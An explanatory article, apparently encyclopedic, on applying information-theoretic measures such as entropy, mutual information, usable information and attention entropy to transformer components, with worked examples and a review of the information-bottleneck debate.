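# Information-theoretic analyses of transformer components

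## The parts of a transformer and the basic measures of information

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current language models are transformers. Information theory is the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to measure how much information a message carries and how much of it gets through a noisy channel. Researchers have computed entropies, mutual information and channel capacities for individual parts of a transformer to try to find out what those parts do. Most of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. A smaller body of work treats the whole network as one communication system.

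### One token's path through the network

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" because "keys" is plural. If each word is one token, the model makes this prediction at the fifth position, "cabinet", but the prediction depends on "keys", three positions earlier.

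The model first looks up "cabinet" in the embedding table to get a vector, and some models add a second vector that encodes the word's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case, and can have tens of thousands in the largest models.

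The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP). Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after block $\ell$. In the standard design, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, write out in full, one block computes

$$u_t = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{c} \mathrm{head}_c\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t + \mathrm{FFN}(u_t).$$

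An attention head works as follows. From the vector at "cabinet" it computes a query, and from the vector at each position up to and including "cabinet" it computes a key and a value, all by multiplication with learned matrices. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights $a_{tj}$. The head's output is a weighted average of the values, which one more matrix maps back to the width of the stream:

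$$\mathrm{head}(\dots)_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, W_V h_j.$$

If the weight on "keys" is 0.8, then most of what the head adds at "cabinet" comes from "keys", and this can include the information that "keys" is plural. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that the attention weights and the product $W_O W_V$ have separate roles. The weights determine which positions contribute, while $W_O W_V$ determines what the head takes from each position and how that appears at the destination. Measuring only the weights therefore doesn't show what information the head moves.

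The feed-forward layer has the form $\mathrm{FFN}(u_t) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u_t + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function of each coordinate. The layer applies the same function at each position $t$ without access to other positions, so information about "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet" only through an attention head. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a "zero-layer" transformer that embeds a token and converts it straight into a prediction. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding feed-forward layers would let it compute a more complex function of that one token, but its prediction after "cabinet" would still be the same whether the sentence had begun with "key" or "keys".

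After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector at a position is exactly the embedding plus the sum of all head and feed-forward outputs at that position. Researchers can therefore study any one term of the sum separately, which is a large part of why component-level work is attractive.

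The terms are not independent, though, because what a head adds depends on what earlier components have added. The formulas above also leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this omission is usually justified on the grounds that, for a fixed input, normalisation is close to a linear map times a scalar, so most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Some newer models also have more than one residual stream. The model in *Motif 3* (2026) has four in parallel, with learned mappings that mix them differently for each token. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such designs, which is the problem that motivates *Ablate and Rescue* (2026).

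### One noisy bit

One example is enough to introduce all the measures. Someone tosses a fair coin and sends the result $X$, a 0 or a 1, through a channel that flips it 10% of the time. The value that arrives is $Y$.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in bits, or in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if the logarithms are natural. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. The entropy of $n$ equally likely outcomes is $\log_2 n$, the maximum for $n$ outcomes. Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* illustrates the practical meaning of entropy with a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and so has an entropy of 1.75 bits. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses exactly 1.75 binary digits per letter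 on average, and no lossless code can have a lower average.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known:

$$H(X\mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(x\mid y).$$

Whichever value arrives, it is right with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is that of a 90/10 coin, 0.47 bit. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bit}.$$

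A channel that flips 10% of its binary digits transmits only about half a bit per use, because the recipient does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon gives a similar example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second with 1% errors. It transmits 919 bits a second, not the 990 left after subtracting the errors. Subtracting errors would also give 500 bits a second for a line whose output had nothing to do with its input, because half the digits would be right by luck, even though such a line transmits no information. A channel that erases 10% of its digits and leaves visible gaps delivers 0.9 bit per use. The online notes *Channel Capacity* list this figure beside 0.531 for the flipping channel.

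The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to encode data that follow $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the coin example, the recipient's probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) before anything arrives and (0.1, 0.9) after a 1 arrives. The divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is 0.531 bits, while the divergence in the other direction is 0.737 bits. Because the two values differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a reported value is ambiguous unless the order of the distributions is given.

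That 0.531 turns up again is no accident. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

For the noisy bit, the four joint probabilities are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, compared with 0.25 each under independence, and the sum is 0.531 bits. The formula is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, so $Y$ gives as much information about $X$ as $X$ gives about $Y$. Relabeling the values also leaves the result unchanged. A channel that flips the bit 90% of the time has the same mutual information as one that flips it 10% of the time, since a recipient who knew the flip rate could reverse every digit. Mutual information measures how much an ideal recipient could learn about one variable from the other, but it does not show that an actual recipient,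 such as a later layer of a network, extracts that information.

Now let $Y$ pass through a second channel, which flips 20% of what it receives, to give $Z$. The data processing inequality states that if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

The proof follows the exercise solutions of Boulder Theoretical Biophysics' *Neuroscience Mini-course* (2019). Someone who already has $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from $Z$, so $H(X\mid Y,Z) = H(X\mid Y)$. Removing $Y$ cannot reduce the uncertainty, so $H(X\mid Z) \ge H(X\mid Y)$. Subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.15* uses these two channels. The errors sometimes cancel, so the final digit is wrong with probability $0.1\times0.8 + 0.9\times0.2 = 0.26$. The first channel alone passes 0.53 bit and the second alone 0.28, but together they pass only 0.17, and no processing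 of the output can recover the difference.

In a transformer, the condition "only through $Y$" holds for the full set of residual stream vectors but can fail for the vector at a single position. The full set after a block is a function of the full set before it, so the information it holds about the prompt cannot grow with depth. A single vector can gain information about the prompt from other positions. For example, the vector at "cabinet" starts as only an embedding of "cabinet", and gains information about "keys" when an attention head copies it from another position.

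Channel capacity, finally, is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the flipping channel, the mutual information is easier to compute as $H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$. The second term is 0.469 bit for any source, and the first is at most 1 bit, which the fair coin achieves, so the capacity is 0.531 bit per use. If the sender instead transmits a 1 nine times out of ten, the same channel carries only 0.21 bit per use. Low mutual information can therefore come from a predictable source as easily as from a poor channel, so a low value for an attention head measured on one set of texts may be due to the texts.

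Capacity matters because Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, but takes three channel uses per bit. Better codes can get close to the capacity of 0.531 bit per use with almost no errors, but they need to spread the message over many channel uses. There is no particular reason to think that a trained transformer uses such codes.

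### What Shannon's model requires

Shannon's communication system has five parts. A source picks a message, and a transmitter (the encoder) turns it into a signal. The signal crosses a channel, where noise acts on it. A receiver (the decoder) then reconstructs the message for a destination, the person or thing it is meant for. In the noisy-bit example, the coin is the source, the threefold repetition is the encoder, the majority vote is the decoder, and the random flips are the noise.

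Shannon called an effect noise only if the received signal depends on both the transmitted signal and a second, random variable. If the same transmitted signal always produces the same received signal, the effect is "distortion". One can in principle undo distortion completely, as long as no two transmitted signals produce the same received signal.

Elhage and colleagues called the residual stream a communication channel because "it doesn't do any processing itself and all layers communicate through it". They also called its dimensions "bandwidth", and expected them to be in high demand because a single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper, uses the term "low-rank communication channels" for small subspaces of the stream that earlier layers write to and later layers read from.

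But the picture does not specify which parts of a transformer correspond to Shannon's source, channel, receiver and noise. The source could be the whole prompt, the previous token, or just whether the subject is plural. The channel could be one head, the stream between two blocks, or everything from the embedding to the output. The receiver could be a later head or a separately trained classifier. Noise is the hardest part to identify. With fixed weights and no random elements switched on, a transformer computes the same vectors from the same prompt every time, which Shannon would call distortion rather than noise. This determinism can make mutual information inside the network trivial or infinite.

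The number of dimensions also does not determine capacity. A single real number with Gaussian noise and a limit on signal power has a capacity of $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$ bits, where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. The capacity is 1 bit at a ratio of 3 and 2 bits at a ratio of 15, and it grows without limit as the noise vanishes. A stream of 768 dimensions therefore has no definite capacity in bits until someone specifies the range of allowed inputs and either the noise or the precision. This does not affect the results of Elhage and colleagues, which rest on products of weight matrices and not on any quantity in bits.

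### One place or the whole network

Studies fall into two quite different kinds, depending on how one fills in those parts. A component-level analysis measures a quantity in a single head, layer or feature, or in a small group of these. A whole-network analysis examines what reaches the output, or how all the parts connect.

Suppose a researcher writes sentences that begin with "The key" or "The keys", each half the time, and trains a classifier to guess which from the vector at the later word "cabinet", halfway up the network. The classifier is right 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Its guess then carries 0.53 bit about the subject, and by the data processing inequality the vector holds at least that much. This result describes the vector, but it does not show that the model uses that information to choose between "is" and "are". It also does not limit how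 much information about the subject the output can carry, because an attention head in a later block can still copy the plural directly from the position of "keys".

Removing components and measuring the effect tests more directly whether a model uses them, but the effect may not be specific to the task being studied. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the heads and feed-forward layers that matter for each of six tasks in five models. The same components recurred across examples of a task, and removing them substantially lowered accuracy on most tasks. But removing the components found for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding components and 5.4 for another.

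Studies of whole networks take quite different approaches. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) treats a complete language model as a channel with feedback, because each token the model generates becomes part of its next input. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) examines individual components and scores every possible pair of one that writes to the residual stream and a later one that reads from it, about 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small. The scores, which are not in bits, depend only on the weights and measure how well the two components' directions align. They show which routes the weights allow, whether or not a given prompt uses them.

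## When mutual information inside a network is meaningful

Let $X$ be the prompt and $T$ the vectors after some block of a transformer that runs without random elements. Anyone who knows $X$ can compute $T$ exactly, so $H(T\mid X)=0$ and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T\mid X) = H(T).$$

When a layer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the layer. For almost every network, that entropy is either constant or infinite and does not depend on what the network has learned.

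### Eight prompts, three bits

Suppose a model receives one of eight equally likely prompts of the form "The ... of the cabinet", where the gap holds "key", "keys", "door", "doors", "hinge", "hinges", "shelf" or "shelves". The entropy of the prompt is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If each prompt produces a different set of vectors $T$ after block 5, then $T$ also has eight equally likely values and $H(T)$ is 3 bits, even if the vectors differ only in the sixth decimal place. $H(T)$ is also 3 bits after block 1 and after the last block, both before and after training. Every layer also holds exactly 1 bit about whether the subject is plural, because the vectors identify the prompt and the prompt contains the noun.

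All this depends on different prompts producing different vectors, which they almost always do. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, even for the vector at the last position alone. They take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. Because the parts of a transformer are smooth, this function is real-analytic (it equals a power series around every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make an attention head copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of choosing weights in that set, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it.

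They also looked for collisions in six trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-position vector at any layer they checked. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, compared with a collision threshold of one millionth. From the vectors at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) starts from the result that only one text fits a given set of GPT-2 vectors, and treats computing that text efficiently as the only difficulty.

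The theorem fails when two tokens have identical embeddings, and rounding can merge vectors that would otherwise differ. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the proof to each layer separately and reports tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. The tests found no collisions with activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The theory also treats weights as exact real numbers and leaves out common training practices such as clipping and low-precision updates.

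The information at a single position does change. The vector at "cabinet" starts with 0 bits about which of the eight prompts was given, and the first attention layer raises this to 3 bits, where it stays in later layers. The earlier classifier recovered 0.53 bit about the subject from this vector, so it missed 0.47 bit that the vector held.

Continuous inputs can make $I(X;T)$ infinite, because a real number has unlimited digits and a smooth invertible function preserves the information in all of them. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, restate a theorem that this happens in every layer, for almost all weights, if the input has a continuous distribution and the activation function is a standard one such as tanh, sigmoid or leaky ReLU. The result holds even for narrow layers, because a few real numbers can encode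 the input in arbitrarily fine variations. Text is discrete, so $I(X;T)$ is normally constant in a language model, but the infinite case applies when someone models embeddings or images as continuous variables.

### Bins, noise and kernels

To get a number that depends on the network, one must give up some precision. The oldest way is binning, which divides the range of each coordinate into intervals and records only which interval a value falls in. Suppose one coordinate takes the values 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.45 for the four singular prompts and 1.05, 1.15, 1.35 and 1.45 for the four plural ones. With bins that start at zero, the results are:

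| Bin width | Occupied bins | Bits about the prompt | Bits about singular or plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network is the same in every row. A researcher who used a width of 0.5 might conclude that the coordinate keeps the plural and discards the noun, although it still encodes the noun to at least four-digit accuracy.

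Rescaling the values has the same effect as changing the bin width. If all eight values are divided by five, bins of width 0.1 give 1 bit instead of 3. If the next layer multiplies them by five again, the estimate returns to 3 bits, but true mutual information cannot increase this way, by the data processing inequality. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, saw this kind of violation when they used 30 bins on a network with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. This matters for transformers because, as von Strauss found, raw distances between prompts tend to grow with depth as the vectors get longer. With bins of fixed width, the estimate can therefore rise through the network when only the scale has changed.

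Binning fails in the opposite direction when there are many coordinates. Two bins per coordinate in a 768-dimensional stream make $2^{768}$ cells, so almost every prompt in any feasible sample is likely to be alone in its cell, and the estimate returns to $\log_2 n$ for $n$ prompts.

One can instead add random noise $\varepsilon$ to the vectors before measuring. If the noise is independent of the prompt,

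$$I(X;T+\varepsilon) = h(T+\varepsilon) - h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h$ is differential entropy, the counterpart of entropy for continuous variables. Very weak noise leaves nearly 3 bits in the example. Noise that blurs the values within each group, but not the gap between the groups, leaves little more than the 1 bit about number. A kernel density estimate comes to much the same thing: it places a smooth bump on each data point and computes the entropy of the resulting density. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that the standard deviation of the noise and the width of the bumps both play the role of the bin size. All three methods describe how far apart the vectors are compared with a length that the researcher chose.

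That choice is less arbitrary if the noise is part of the network. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) adds Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during both training and use, which makes mutual information finite and dependent on the network's weights. Small amounts of noise did little harm. A convolutional network classifying handwritten digits made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 with 0.2, and 2,200 with 0.5. However, the result describes the noisy network, which may resemble the original but isn't the same. Estimation is also difficult for wide layers, because the number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the layer's width. For one of the paper's small networks, guaranteeing an estimate within about 0.8 nat required 4 billion samples under the worst-case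 bound, though 4 million were enough in practice. The later work that measures what an attention head transmits also adds noise, but to the head's output and with a learned strength.

Matrix-based entropy avoids estimating a distribution at all. Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, start from a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that scores the similarity of two data points, with a score of 1 for a point and itself. The scores for all pairs of $n$ points form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$ (the Gram matrix). If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are never negative and sum to one, the matrix-based entropy of order $\alpha$ is

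$$S_\alpha(K) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i^{\alpha}.$$

This is the formula for Rényi entropy with eigenvalues in place of probabilities. Rényi entropy is a family that includes Shannon entropy as the limit $\alpha \to 1$. If the eight prompts produce vectors with no similarity, all eight eigenvalues are 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. If all eight vectors coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. Two tight groups of four, with no similarity between the groups, give two eigenvalues of 1/2 and an entropy of 1 bit.

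Matrix-based entropy measures the diversity of a set of vectors, roughly as the logarithm of the number of distinct groups or directions among them. Its estimates converge at a rate independent of the vectors' dimension, a major advantage over binning for a wide residual stream. But it is not the Shannon entropy of the layer. *DiME* (2023), which builds a training objective on it, calls such quantities "tractable surrogates". The kernel and its width determine which vectors count as similar, so the result again depends on a chosen scale. For $n$ vectors, it cannot exceed $\log_2 n$. If matrix-based entropy falls from one layer to the next, the vectors have become more alike, but the later layer may still identify every prompt.

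### Variational bounds and usable information

The remaining methods measure how well a trained predictor does. Let $Y$ be a property of the prompt, such as the number of the subject, and let $q(y\mid t)$ be the probability that a classifier assigns to $y$ after receiving the vector $t$. The classifier's average log loss, or cross-entropy, is never less than $H(Y\mid T)$, so

$$I(Y;T) \;\ge\; H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid T)\big].$$

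This is a variational lower bound. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) derives it by splitting the cross-entropy into the true conditional entropy and the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the classifier's, which is the gap between the bound and the true mutual information. The classifier that is right 90% of the time reaches its 0.53 bit only if it assigns probability 0.9 to every guess. If it is overconfident and assigns 0.99 instead, the cross-entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bit and the bound falls to 0.32, even though the vector and the accuracy haven't changed.

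Such bounds work fairly well for a property with a few possible values. They are much less reliable for large amounts of information, such as everything a layer holds about a long prompt. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) note in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* that one popular estimator, CPC, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, the number of examples it compares at once. With batches of 1,024, its estimate is at most 10 bits, even if the true value is 100. Another estimator, NWJ, has no such limit, but its variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

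Xu and colleagues proposed to make the limits of the predictor part of the definition. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, for example all linear classifiers. Each $f$ in the family takes a vector $t$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability distribution over $Y$. The usable information from $T$ to $Y$, also called $\mathcal V$-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T),$$

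$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\big],$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ has the same form without the input. In words, it is the reduction in log loss that the best allowed predictor gets from $T$. The family must also allow every predictor to ignore its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains all possible predictors, the definition gives back Shannon's mutual information.

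The arithmetic for usable information looks almost the same as for the variational bound, where a weak classifier is an error to reduce. But usable information measures what the recipient can do, so a low value may be correct.

Computation can also increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same Shannon information about its topic as the plain text but far less that an ordinary reader can use. A feed-forward layer can make information usable, much as decryption does. Let a vector hold two independent fair bits $A$ and $B$, and let $Y$ be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The vector determines $Y$, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear (logistic) classifier can do no better than assign 0.5 to both answers, so the usable information for that family is 0. If the layer computes $Y$ and writes it to a separate coordinate, the usable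 information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1. Usable information is helpful for analyzing deterministic networks because it can violate the data processing inequality in this way, and so can reflect what a layer has computed.

The measure is also directional, because $Y$ may be easy to predict from $T$ even when $T$ is hard to predict from $Y$. If the predictor family is not too complex and its log losses are bounded, the error of an estimate from $n$ samples typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, even in high dimensions. However, each value depends on the family, so "0.6 bit of usable information" means little without knowing which predictors were allowed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare representations because a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information.

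### The information-plane dispute

Much of the caution about these measures comes from a debate over small image and toy-data classifiers that began before most work on transformers. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had proposed the information bottleneck principle, under which a good representation $T$ keeps as much information as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the input $X$. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted estimates of $I(X;T)$ and $I(T;Y)$ against each other through training, on a graph known as the information plane. Their network classified 12-bit inputs, had hidden layers of between 10 and 3 neurons, and used the tanh activation function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. With each neuron's output divided into 30 bins, both quantities rose quickly at first, and then $I(X;T)$ fell slowly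 for most of training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby interpreted this second phase as compression, in which the network discards irrelevant detail, and argued that it explains why deep networks generalise to new data.

Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase, compression, depends on the activation function. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount, the same network with ReLU hidden layers classified about as well, but those layers showed no compression. Saxe and colleagues also trained a tanh network on only 30% of the data, and it still compressed despite overfitting badly. They found that a linear network generalised well without compressing. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby answered on the public review forum that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network with both phases. The critics tried two more estimators and still found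 no general compression phase.

Goldfeld and colleagues then pointed out that $I(X;T)$ in such networks did not need to be estimated. The dataset had 4,096 inputs, so the true value in the tanh network was 12 bits in every hidden layer throughout training, and the curves measured with very small bins were almost flat at that value. The observed fall was in the binned entropy, which dropped because inputs of the same class moved closer together and began to share bins. In networks with built-in noise, where mutual information can fall, it also tracked this clustering. Some networks generalised better when training suppressed tight clusters.

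Lorenzen and colleagues also removed the estimation problem, by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values. The rounding was part of the computation, so they could calculate mutual information exactly by counting. With tanh, the output layer and the last hidden layer compressed, while mutual information in the earlier hidden layers stayed almost constant. With ReLU, only the output layer compressed on the original task. A handwritten-digit network with a bottleneck of two ReLU neurons showed small compression phases, but wider and more accurate networks lost almost no information before the last layer, even with 8-bit activations.

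The original curves are reproducible, and compression can be real in a small network with coarse activations. Compression is not a general feature of training, however, and Geiger's review found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one. Transformer layers are much wider than any in this dispute, so a reported fall in the "information" between prompt and layer most likely reflects the geometry of the activations, unless the model is noisy or its activations are very coarse.

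### What an attention head could extract

Usable information is defined relative to a family of predictors, and a natural choice for studying a network component is the set of functions that the component itself could compute. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's frozen vectors to predict some property of the text. It proposes that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that reads those vectors. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether probes should be simple or powerful. A sufficiently powerful probe is subject to the determinism problem, because every layer that preserves the sentence then has the same information about its grammar, while a linear probe may be weaker than the component that reads the vectors.

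They applied the rule to syntax and attention heads. The property to predict was the sentence's dependency tree, in which each word except the root is attached to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", for instance, "the" attaches to "cabinet". The attentional probe has a query matrix and a key matrix of the same size as a real head's, but starts with random values. From the frozen vectors $r$ it computes attention weights $w_{ij}$ between pairs of words, in the usual way. It then assigns each possible tree $a$ the probability

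$$q(a\mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'}\prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}},$$

so a tree is likely if the weights along all its edges are high. The sum runs over every possible tree for the sentence, far too many to list, but a theorem about graphs makes it possible to compute the sum efficiently. Training adjusts only the two matrices, to make the correct trees as probable as possible. The final log loss gives an estimate of the usable information for the family of all single attention heads.

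For English, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that a sentence carries on average 31.2 bits about its syntax tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits, or 90%, from the vectors in layer 7 of BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence in both directions. The best layers of two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa, gave 27.7 and 25.5 bits. BERT's 3.2-bit shortfall is about the uncertainty of choosing among nine equally likely trees. An untrained network with BERT's architecture did not give comparable results, so the accessible syntax comes from training and not merely from the presence of the words. The pattern also held for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for queries and keys, recovered at most 23 bits in English, which shows how much the measurement depends on the probe.

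The percentages depend on the 31.2-bit figure, which is an estimate from a separate deep network. The true value is the same for all three trained models by the determinism argument, so the study uses one estimate for all of them.

A head with this architecture could extract the 28.0 bits if it were trained to do so. Pimentel and colleagues also put the existing attention weights of BERT's own heads into the same formula and compared the resulting trees with the correct ones. Almost the whole syntax tree is available to these heads, but no single head's weights strongly resembled it. Several heads might each follow a few grammatical relations, which earlier work partly supports, or a head might use syntax in a form that this formula does not detect. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether BERT uses the information at all. Testing this would require an intervention, such as removing the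 syntactic information from the vectors and checking whether the model's attention weights and predictions change.

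## The entropy of attention weights

The weights in one row of attention are positive and sum to one, so they have an entropy like any probability distribution:

$$H(a_t) = -\sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\log_2 a_{tj}.$$

The attention entropy of a head at position $t$ measures how widely the head spreads its weights. If a head gives each of four tokens a weight of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 4 for the equal weights and 1.18 for the unequal ones.

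Attention entropy is useful for diagnosing training and for deciding how much computation a head needs. It is a poor measure of how much information a head passes on, because its formula leaves out the value vectors and covers only one input at a time.

### Score size and context length

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores. In the sharp row, the leading token's score exceeds the other three by $\ln 97$, about 4.6. Doubling the scores lowers the entropy from 0.24 to 0.005 bits, and halving them raises it to 1.15 bits. A head can therefore become sharper just because its query and key matrices grow in magnitude.

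A longer context has the opposite effect. If the leading token keeps its advantage of 4.6 while more low-scoring tokens join the row, its weight falls to 0.5 with 98 tokens in total and to 0.09 with 1,000. At 1,000 tokens, the entropy is 9.5 bits out of a possible 10.0. To keep a weight of 0.97 among 1,000 tokens, the leading token would need an advantage of about 10.4. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, $\log n$ for $n$ tokens, tends to 1 as the context grows. Some researchers report this ratio, the normalised entropy, because raw values from rows of different lengths aren't comparable.

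### Entropy collapse

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "entropy collapse" in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They tracked attention entropy during training and found that the loss tended to oscillate or diverge when entropy was very low. When they doubled the default learning rate of a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, attention entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

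They also proved how low the entropy can go. Let $T$ be the number of tokens and $X$ the matrix of their vectors. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of $W_K W_Q^\top$ times that of $XX^\top$, and let $\beta = \exp(-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)})$. Then every row has an entropy, in nats, of at least

$$\ln\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}.$$

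The proof finds the lowest entropy a row of $T$ scores can produce when the scores form a vector of length at most $\sigma$. The minimum occurs when one score is high and the rest are equally low, as in the sharp row above. For four scores and a length of 3.96, the minimum is 0.24 bit, and doubling the length lowers it to 0.005 bit. For large $\sigma$ the minimum falls roughly as $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, so moderate growth in the weight matrices is enough to allow a collapse. Growth doesn't force a collapse, since a head with very large matrices still attends evenly if all its scores are equal.

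Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ by

$$\widehat W = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W,$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$ and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. The layer can still represent the same functions, but its spectral norm now changes only through $\gamma$. Under common optimisers such as Adam, the norm of an ordinary weight matrix tends to grow faster the larger the matrix is.

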